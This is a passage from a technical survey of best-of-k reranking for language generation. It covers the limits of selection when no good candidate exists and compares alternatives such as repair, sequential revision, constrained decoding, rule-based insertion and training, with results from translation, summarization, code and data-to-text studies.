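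Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, since a correct final answer counts toward coverage whether or not the reasoning behind it makes sense. If a question's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, it will almost certainly appear among 10,000 random guesses.

Finding a rare correct output also requires a very accurate checker. If one candidate in 1,000 is correct, it takes about 2,300 candidates to have a 90% chance of getting at least one. A checker that passes every correct candidate and only 1% of wrong ones will still pass about ten wrong candidates for each correct one. The checker's false-pass rate has to be far below the generator's rate of correct outputs. A program that verifies formal proofs can meet this standard, but a keyword search for facts in a restaurant description probably can't.

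Without such a checker, the extra coverage often goes unused:

- On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's coverage reached 100% with 10,000 attempts, but majority voting leveled off at 87%, as Bay and Yearick report. If the generator's most common answer is wrong, more votes only make that answer more certain to win.
- In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 candidates raised coverage on a set of hard problems from 60.3% to 68.9%. A learned selector's accuracy went from 37.9% to 38.0%.

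A good learned scorer can do better at moderate k. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested two scorers on GSM-Plus, another collection of math problems. One judged each answer separately, and the other compared answers in pairs.

| k | Coverage | Judged separately | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6% | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 61.2% | 69.7% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 62.8% | 75.5% |

The pairwise scorer captured 77% to 80% of the available improvement at every k, so adding candidates kept improving the results. Separate judgments became less useful as k grew because they produced more ties. With eight candidates, several answers shared the top score on 93% of the problems. The objection is therefore right when a correct output is rare but can be found with a feasible amount of sampling, and the scorer can still distinguish it from many wrong ones.

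### Errors learned from the training data

Generators often repeat an error because they learned it in training. The E2E restaurant collection contains many examples that would teach a model to leave out facts. One crowd worker, describing a riverside coffee shop called Cotto, added that it was in the city center and left out the price. According to a program that matches facts to phrases, about 18% of the facts in the training inputs were missing from the human text, wrong, or accompanied by such additions.

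Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, tested how much this matters. They kept the human sentences and used the matching program to correct each input so that it listed the facts its sentence stated. They then trained TGen, the system whose reranker subtracts 100 for each factual disagreement, separately on the original and the corrected pairs. For each version, they tried three ways of choosing from the beam: taking the most probable sentence, using TGen's learned reranker, and using a stronger reranker that counted errors with the matching program. The table shows slot error rates, averaged over five training runs.

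| Test inputs | Training data | No reranker | Learned reranker | Matching program as reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 15.94% | 4.27% | 1.80% |
| Original | Cleaned | 0.97% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Cleaned | Original | 10.31% | 4.05% | 2.24% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 1.72% | 0.87% | 0.70% |

On both test sets, the generator trained on cleaned data made fewer errors without reranking than the original generator made with the strongest reranker. The comparison favors that reranker, because it chose sentences using the same matching program that the evaluation used to count errors. It picks the sentence with the fewest counted errors, so 1.80% is the lowest rate that any selection from those beams could have achieved on this metric. Nearly all of the remaining errors were omissions.

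However, the cleaned generator had a similar advantage. The matching program prepared its training data, so the generator may have learned wordings that the program recognizes easily. The program also made at least one mistake in 39 of the 200 training examples that the researchers checked.

A manual check makes it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement. The researchers examined 100 outputs from each version of TGen with the learned reranker and found 22 missing facts with the original training data and none with the cleaned data. The program had made only two mistakes across 400 outputs. The researchers did not manually check the comparison between cleaned data without reranking and original data with the strongest reranker.

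The generator had learned to omit facts mostly from training sentences whose human writers had omitted them. Correcting only the inputs for those sentences lowered the error rate without reranking from 15.94% to 2.61%, while correcting only the inputs for sentences that added facts lowered it to 13.09%.

Cleaning the training data does not always reduce errors much. When Dušek and colleagues trained the generator of Wen and colleagues on cleaned data, its error rate on the original test inputs fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%. A team that cannot retrain its generator cannot use cleaning, but it can still run the test with the matching program, which chooses candidates with the evaluation metric itself. If many errors remain after that, improving the scorer will not remove them.

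### Long outputs

The longer an output is, the less likely it is to be completely correct. Suppose a report must state 30 facts, and the generator gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole report is then correct with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The probability that a set of eight reports contains a perfect one is 1 − (1 − 0.9³⁰)⁸, or about 29%.

Selection still helps in this example. A typical report contains 27 correct facts, and the best of eight contains 29.1 on average, so a perfect scorer would remove about two thirds of the errors. But if a single wrong fact makes the report unusable, as with a wrong dose in a medical summary, the relevant figure is the 29% chance that at least one of the eight candidates has no errors. Raising that chance to 90% would take 54 candidates, or almost 1,300 for a report with 60 facts.

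Selecting smaller pieces avoids much of this problem. If the 30 facts are split into ten sentences of three facts each, each sentence is correct 73% of the time. With eight versions of every sentence and a perfect check, the system can assemble a completely correct report more than 99.9% of the time. This assumes that the drafts divide the facts among sentences in the same way, which real drafts rarely do.

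The result also depends on the errors being independent. If the generator always gets the same three facts wrong and the other 27 right, its average is still 90%, but selecting whole reports or single sentences will never produce a perfect report. Wang and colleagues, whose system builds summaries from sentences of several drafts, state the same limitation, that selection cannot recover a fact every draft omits.

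The system orders the chosen sentences by finding the most similar source sentence for each one and following the order of the source. It leaves the sentences unchanged because rewriting could introduce new errors.

In the blind evaluation described earlier, people preferred the assembled summary in 61 of 100 pairs and the directly generated one in 26. On a five-point scale, the assembled summaries scored higher for consistency with the source (4.47 versus 4.03) but slightly lower for coherence (4.36 versus 4.42). The difference in coherence could be due to chance, and only one person judged each pair. However, these summaries were only about three sentences long, and a longer text has more places where neighboring sentences may not fit together.

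Combining sentences from different drafts can also create an error that no draft contained. Suppose one draft says "The mayor met the union leader", and another says "He resigned on Friday" after a sentence about the mayor's deputy. Both drafts are correct, but together the two sentences suggest that the mayor or the union leader resigned. Checking each sentence separately can miss this error, and Wang and colleagues' system does not model how sentences depend on each other.

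### Errors the scorer cannot see

Even if the candidate set contains the right output, the scorer may lack the information to identify it. An English sentence such as "You are late" has two common German translations, one with the informal "du" and one with the formal "Sie". The set may contain both, but a scorer given only the English sentence as context can't determine whether the speaker is addressing a friend or a customer. If the two situations are equally common, the scorer will be right half the time, whichever translation it ranks higher.

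Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their example, all but one of the candidates are acceptable, and a hidden fact determines which one is not. That fact doesn't affect what the generator writes, so the candidates don't reveal it, however many there are, and no scorer can reliably avoid the bad one.

Qwen3.6-27B wrote eight candidates for each SWE-bench task, and at least one was correct for 79.2% of the tasks. The system solved 67.0% of the tasks when the scorer saw only the task description and the proposed changes, and 69.6% when the scorer could also read the project's code, with the same candidates.

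According to the paper, the scorer's share of the available improvement rose from 24% to 40%. These shares imply that a random candidate was correct 63% of the time, but another table in the paper lists 66.4% for this generator. With the higher baseline, the shares would be about 5% and 25%. The gain of 2.6 percentage points is the same with either baseline, but how much the scorer still missed is less clear.

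### Requirements that conflict

Sometimes no text can satisfy every requirement. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, give the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" as an example. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the teacher's gender, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. If a client wants every detail of this sentence in natural English, coverage will probably stay at zero with any generator.

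More often, a candidate that is better in one quality is worse in another. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) lists three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book," with accuracy and fluency each rated out of 25.

| German verb | Accuracy | Fluency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gab" (gave) | 23.0 | 25.0 | 48.0 |
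| "habe … ausgestellt" (have issued) | 24.3 | 24.7 | 49.0 |
| "stellte … aus" (issued, in a formal tense) | 25.0 | 23.0 | 48.0 |

A filter that requires full marks for both accuracy and fluency would reject all three translations. A weighted sum will return the second translation if a point of fluency is worth between 0.41 and 4.3 points of accuracy, and one of the others outside that range, but with any weights the translation it returns will fall short in accuracy, fluency or both.

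Lim and colleagues found that, for most sentences, translations that people rated as more accurate tended to be rated as less fluent. A reranker chooses among translations of the same sentence, so it faces this tradeoff. Across a whole collection of machine translations, the two ratings had a positive correlation of 0.39, because sentences that are easy to translate tend to get high ratings on both.

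Accuracy and fluency do not always conflict. In the same collection, 58% of the translations had full marks for accuracy and 56% for fluency, so at least 14% had both. When the two conflict, the choice of scorer determines which one is favored, sometimes without anyone noticing. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that most popular translation metrics favor accuracy, so a team that reranks with one of these metrics will tend to give up fluency.

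### Properties of many outputs together

A scorer that handles each source separately can't control properties of the whole collection. Suppose the restaurant site needs 1,000 descriptions, and the generator begins half of its candidates with the name and half with the location. Both openings are fine, but the scorer rates name-first descriptions slightly higher. With eight candidates per restaurant, it will return a location-first description only if all eight begin that way, which has a 1 in 256 chance. About 996 of the 1,000 pages will then begin with the name, making the site more monotonous than it would have been without reranking, even though each page is good by itself.

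Flamich and colleagues' definition of naturalness also applies to whole collections. They call a translation system perfectly natural if nobody can distinguish its outputs, taken together, from texts originally written in the target language. One mention of a "female teacher" is ordinary English, but a collection that uses the phrase for every "Lehrerin" is recognizably translated. By this definition, a program that ignored its source and returned random English texts would be perfectly natural, so a team has to measure accuracy as well.

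Selection can restore some variety if the scorer also reads the outputs already chosen for other sources. For example, it could subtract points for an opening that already appears too often on the site. This works for the restaurant site because nearly every candidate set contains both openings.

Reranking cannot supply missing kinds of output if the generator hardly ever produces them. *HypoSpace* (2025) tests whether language models can find all the explanations that fit a set of observations. Suppose there are 20 valid explanations, but the generator gives one of the same four 99.9% of the time. 100 draws will include many valid answers but usually only four different ones, and the expected number of new explanations among them is about 0.1. *HypoSpace* found such concentrated distributions in leading models in all the areas it studied, and concludes that finding the rest requires changing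 how the model samples, not just sampling more.

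## What works when the candidate set holds no good output

If the Aromi set contains only A, which omits the riverside, and C, which includes a low price that isn't in the source, the system needs a new sentence. The table lists six ways to get one.

| Method | In the Aromi example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair from a diagnosis | Tell the generator that A lacks the riverside | A scorer that explains its score, and more calls |
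| Revision in sequence | Ask the generator for a better version of A | More calls, one after another |
| Better examples | Put good descriptions of other restaurants in the prompt | A collection of high-scoring outputs, and longer prompts |
| Required words | Make the generator use "riverside" | Control over each step of generation |
| Insertion by rule | Put "in riverside area" into A | A phrase for every fact |
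| Training | Train the generator on complete descriptions | Access to the weights |

All six can exceed the ceiling on selection because they add outputs that the first set lacked, but drawing more ordinary candidates does that too. If each draw has a 10% chance of being acceptable, all eight candidates in a set fail 43% of the time, and drawing eight more produces at least one acceptable output in 57% of those cases. A method that finds an acceptable output for half of the failed sets may therefore be no better than plain sampling, so a fair test has to give both the same amount of computation.

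### Repairing a candidate from a diagnosis

A scorer that checks a list of requirements finds out what is wrong with each candidate, but best-of-k uses only the total score. Verify-Repair-Reselect (VRR), the method that Tomihari and Ichikawa propose, passes the details back to the generator:

1. VRR starts with essential requirements for the type of task, such as a program's correct handling of boundary cases. A language model adds minor ones for the specific problem before it sees any candidate.
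2. The model judges whether each candidate satisfies each requirement, violates it or leaves the matter unclear. It has to cite evidence, such as a line of code or a failed test.
3. If at least one candidate scores 0.5 or more and fewer than three essential judgments are unclear, VRR returns the top candidate.
4. Otherwise, the model writes three new candidates: a repair of the top one, a repair of the runner-up and a solution that takes a new approach.
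5. VRR discards new programs that don't compile, fail a public test or duplicate an earlier one. It then chooses between the remaining ones and the original top candidate, using the same requirements.

The table shows the results on the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems from the previous section, with the same five initial programs for both methods.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with five wrong programs | 117 | 215 |
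| Of these, solved by VRR | 18 | 7 |
| All problems solved by selection alone | 924 | 829 |
| All problems solved by VRR | 938 | 839 |
| Problems with a correct program among the first five | 938 | 840 |

VRR with Gemma solved 18 problems whose initial set had no correct program, but it also returned a wrong program for 18 problems whose initial set had a correct one. On sets with both correct and wrong programs, it solved four fewer problems than selection alone, so its lead of 14 came entirely from the new programs. With Qwen, VRR once returned a wrong program although all five initial ones were correct.

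Across eight benchmarks and two models, VRR beat selection alone in nine of 16 comparisons, tied in four and lost in three. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Qwen's accuracy rose from 53.0% to 57.1%, or about eight more correct answers. Tomihari and Ichikawa note that their runs do not establish statistical significance.

The experiments don't compare VRR with drawing more candidates. Three more ordinary programs per failed problem would solve as many of these problems as VRR did if each program had about a 5% chance of being correct for Gemma, or 1% for Qwen. Such rates are plausible after only five failures. VRR's checks and repairs took 109 seconds per problem with Gemma, enough time to write about 14 more programs at the recorded speed. The selector it was compared with took longer, 156 seconds, but the researchers did not control the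 conditions for timing. The repairs could also be twice as long as the initial programs, so the extra length alone may explain some of VRR's successes.

The same model writes, judges and repairs the programs, so it may misread a requirement at every stage. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong program, VRR never attempts a repair. Falsely reported problems can also lead the model to damage good code, although the prompt includes an instruction to recheck each reported problem and ignore those without support.

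A scorer that only ranks candidates can also guide rewriting. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that writes advertising text. A language model writes five versions of an ad, and a scorer trained on past experiments with users ranks them. The language model then takes the ranked list, identifies what the higher-ranked versions have in common, and writes five more.

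The researchers checked the rewritten ads with a second scorer, trained on separate experiments. The table shows the average gain over the first drafts on each scorer's own scale.

| Scorer | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that guided the rewriting | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.277 |
| The independent one | 0.355 | 0.221 | 0.160 |

In the second round, the guiding scorer's ratings rose slightly while the independent scorer's fell. This resembles over-selection, but here the generator is steered toward outputs the guiding scorer rates highly, instead of producing a misleading one by chance.

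After the first round of rewriting, the median ad scored higher than 91% of the first drafts on the independent scorer. To match that by selection, a system would typically need to generate about seven first drafts and pick the best one with the same scorer. This is some evidence that rewriting can achieve more than spending similar effort on extra drafts.

In a field test with 5.1 million email recipients, the best of 40 AI-written texts had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best of ten human-written ones. But the text that the guiding scorer ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and the scorer had ranked the actual winner only 19th. The system therefore produced strong texts that its scorer could not identify. The test included no unrewritten AI drafts, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

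### Revising in sequence

Revision doesn't have to use a scorer at all. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes a translation system that revises first and selects afterward:

1. A language model translates the source, then revises its latest translation seven times, which gives eight candidates.
2. Another language model compares every pair of candidates twice, with the order reversed the second time because judges often favor one position. A win adds a point and a loss subtracts one.
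3. The system returns the candidate with the most points.

The contest entry applied this to two generators, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, then compared each generator's winner with the other generator's candidates. This took 16 translations and 142 comparisons per source.

*Ladders in Chaos* reports results that support sequential drafts, using GPT-4o-mini and six target languages. Choosing from eight sequential candidates scored better on COMET and MetricX than either choosing from eight independent ones or revising without a selection step. However, the comparison equalized only the number of translations. Each revision also has to process the previous version, and a user has to wait while the eight translations are produced one after another.

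The scorer in this test was CometKiwi, a quality-estimation metric closely related to COMET, so metric interference may have exaggerated the gain. The test also measured average quality and did not separately examine sources whose independent candidates were all bad. Human accuracy ratings in the same study suggested that repeated polishing can introduce new errors of meaning.

A second test measured how well scorers agreed with human ratings. For each of 198 English–Chinese and 200 English–Russian texts, the team took eight translations from the previous year's contest. In the table, a rank correlation of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 100 means perfect agreement. Picking at random would select the best translation 12.5% of the time.

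| Scorer | Correlation, Chinese | Best one found, Chinese | Correlation, Russian | Best one found, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 22.4 | 20.2% | 30.6 | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 10.0 | 20.7% | 15.7 | 32.5% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL, scoring separately | 2.3 | 18.2% | 6.4 | 17.5% |

The pairwise judges agreed with people much better than any metric did. The best correlations among the metrics were only 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian. The judges were also clearly better at finding the single best translation for Russian, but for Chinese the Gemini 3.5 judge found it for only about four more texts than MetricX did.

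These translations came from different systems, whereas the method has to choose among versions from the same generator. Landesberg's pilot with chatbot answers suggested that this may be harder. In the contest entry, Gemini 3.5 Flash was also both a generator and the judge, so any preference for its own style could have affected the result.

### Showing the generator better examples

Earlier outputs can also serve as examples. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) propose adding only high-scoring outputs to the prompt for the next attempt. They prove that ordinary best-of-k is suboptimal in their model of how a generator works. Sriraman and Block's more favorable result is consistent with this, since it compares best-of-k with other ways of selecting.

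*CarBoN* uses a related idea without changing the prompt. It uses part of its budget to generate ordinary candidates, then adjusts the generator's logits for the rest based on the high-scoring ones. *CarBoN* reports better answers for the same total budget, but the method requires access to the logits, which many commercial models don't provide.

Both methods work poorly when every candidate in the first set is bad, because the highest-scoring candidate is then only the least bad one. If the Aromi set lacked B and D, the generator would learn from a sentence that leaves out the riverside or one that includes an invented price.

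*Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) avoids this by taking examples from other inputs. The system retrieves high-scoring responses to similar requests, and the generator rewrites them in the style and format of the current task. The generator then reads the rewritten examples before producing its candidates, and a scorer chooses among the candidates as usual.

A small change in what the generator tends to produce can make a large difference to the candidate set. If 1% of its outputs mention the riverside, a set of eight candidates has an 8% chance of including at least one that does. If good examples raise the rate to 20%, the chance rises to 83%.

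Lei and colleagues report that, on tests of safety and mathematics, their method outperforms ordinary best-of-k with the same number of responses and needs fewer responses to reach a given level of performance. It scored 88.7% on GSM8K and 54.4% on MATH-500. For the same number of responses, though, it takes more compute, because the system also has to find and rewrite the examples, and the generator has to read them.

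In this method, the scorer determines both the examples and the final choice. Suppose it scores copies of the input highest, as in the restaurant example, so copies get into the prompt. If this raises their share of the generator's outputs from 1% to 10%, best-of-8 will return a copy 57% of the time instead of 8%. Examples can also introduce facts about another restaurant, so the final scorer still has to check each candidate against the source for that candidate.

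### Requiring words from the candidates

A set without a good output may still contain all the parts of one. A says everything correctly except for the missing riverside, which C supplies. Miyano, Kajiwara and Arase (2023), in *Self-Ensemble of N-best Generation Hypotheses by Lexically Constrained Decoding*, combine such parts by generating a new text:

1. The generator produces up to 100 candidates with beam search.
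2. A scorer reads the source with each candidate and predicts, for every token, whether it belongs in the final text.
3. If a token occurs in several candidates, the majority of the predictions decides. The result is a list of required words and a list of banned ones.
4. The generator writes again. At each step, the system looks ahead to estimate which continuations will satisfy the lists, and favors these.

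The experiments covered rewriting indirect replies as direct ones and vice versa, summarizing news, and building sentences from given words. Higher scores in the table are better, and the last column shows the best result from requiring certain words, banning certain words, or doing both.

| Task | Metric | Beam search | Best reranker | New text from word lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to direct replies | BLEU | 35.6 | 36.0 | 37.0 |
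| Direct to indirect replies | BLEU | 26.9 | 27.1 | 30.9 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* summaries | ROUGE-L | 41.0 | 40.4 | 42.0 |
| XSum summaries | ROUGE-L | 37.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| Sentences from given words | CIDEr | 14.3 | 16.2 | 15.6 |

Reranking performed best on the last task. Miyano and colleagues suggest that when many different sentences are acceptable, words from different candidates may not fit together.

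The method took 1.9 seconds per sentence on the indirect-to-direct task, compared with 0.3 for the rerankers. Giving the rerankers more candidates would probably not have closed the gap in BLEU, because the researchers had already chosen the number, up to 100, that worked best for each reranker on validation data.

The researchers also used the human-written reference to make perfect choices. On the indirect-to-direct task, picking the best of 100 whole candidates gave a BLEU score of 59.7, while perfect word lists from the same candidates gave 65.6. The lists therefore have more potential than selection, although BLEU directly rewards giving the generator words from the reference.

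Depending on the task, the actual scorer wrongly banned 20% to 28% of the words in the references and required only 31% to 41% of the words it should have. A mistaken ban can stop the generator from using the right word, an error that reranking cannot cause. The scorer was also trained to predict which words appear in references, and BLEU and ROUGE measure overlap with those words, so the gains may overstate the improvement for readers. One of the two rerankers had a similar advantage because it was trained to predict the evaluation metric.

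### Inserting missing facts by rule

If no candidate mentions "riverside", word lists drawn from the candidates cannot supply it, but the source can. *Search and Learn* (Jolly, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that compares each restaurant description with its source and inserts a prepared phrase for any missing fact, such as "in riverside area". The program tries the phrase at every position in the sentence, keeps the version to which the generator assigns the highest probability, and then moves on to the next missing fact.

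This guarantees that the phrase appears, but not that the sentence makes sense. One result described a restaurant as "near crowne plaza high customer rating in riverside area not family friendly hotel". Jolly and colleagues therefore trained the generator on the repaired sentences instead of using them as final outputs, so that it would learn to include the facts in more natural wording.

The starting model was T5-small trained on 420 inputs with human-written descriptions, about 1% of the E2E training data. The program repaired the model's outputs for another 1,680 inputs, and training continued on both the original and repaired examples. The table compares this with other ways of training the same model.

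| Training data | Slot error rate |
|---|---|
| 420 human descriptions | 16.7% |
| The same, plus 1,680 unrepaired outputs of the generator | 18.0% |
| The same, plus 1,680 repaired outputs | 1.8% |
| 2,100 human descriptions | 3.7% |
| All 42,000 human descriptions | 2.6% |

Repaired outputs gave a lower error rate than human descriptions did, even with all the training data. This is probably because many of the human descriptions leave out facts, as the experiment with cleaned E2E data showed, while the program inserts every fact it finds missing.

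A blind human evaluation confirmed the improvement, which the automatic fact check could have overstated because prepared phrases are also easy for it to recognize. In 50 outputs, three annotators found 81.7% of the facts when the model was trained on unrepaired sentences and 99.6% when it was trained on repaired ones. Average fluency fell slightly, from 2.88 to 2.75 out of 3, while overall quality rose from 2.10 to 2.81.

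Training also worked better than making the insertions at the time of use. The trained generator's sentences scored as more fluent under GPT-2, and it processed the test set in 78 seconds instead of 113. This comparison leaves out the computation for training, which the faster processing would offset only over many requests.

The method depends on knowing exactly what the output must contain. On WikiBio, where the task is to write the opening sentence of a biography from a table of facts, a good sentence leaves many facts out. The program inserted only types of facts that often appeared in the training examples, and the share of table facts in the output rose only from 38.5% to 42.5%. The generator would also learn from any mistakes in the rules. For example, if the program failed to recognize "by the river" as a mention of the riverside, it would insert the fact again, and the generator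 would learn to repeat facts.

### Training on selected outputs

A team can also train the generator on the outputs that best-of-k selects, without repairing them first. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to imitate best-of-k so that it needs to generate only one output per request.

If the imitation were perfect, one output from the new generator would be as good as the best of k from the old one, and reranking could then be added on top. With the same scorer, best-of-8 from a generator that perfectly imitates best-of-8 is equivalent to best-of-64 from the original generator.

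This equivalence doesn't help when the original generator has no chance of producing a good output for a source. Training can then help only if the generator applies what it learned from other sources. For example, it might learn from successful descriptions of other restaurants to mention the area, then do so for Aromi. The training set must therefore contain enough good outputs. The generator in *Search and Learn* got slightly worse when it trained on its own unrepaired outputs, most likely because they repeated its omissions. No scorer had selected those outputs, so the result doesn't directly test training on selected ones.

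Training also preserves the scorer's faults after the scorer is removed. In the restaurant example, best-of-8 returned a copy of the input 7.7% of the time. A generator that perfectly imitates best-of-8 selection would copy the input in 7.7% of its single outputs, and applying best-of-8 again would raise the rate to 47%.

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares training with reranking mathematically, using a simplified task of generating strings of zeros and ones. One method trains the generator on good outputs, while the other leaves it unchanged and trains a scorer for best-of-k. If the models being trained can represent the correct solution, training the generator works better because how fast it learns depends more favorably on output length. If they can't, best-of-k learns faster in some cases. A team rarely knows which situation it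 is in, so it would have to test both methods on its own task, counting the computation used for training and for each request.
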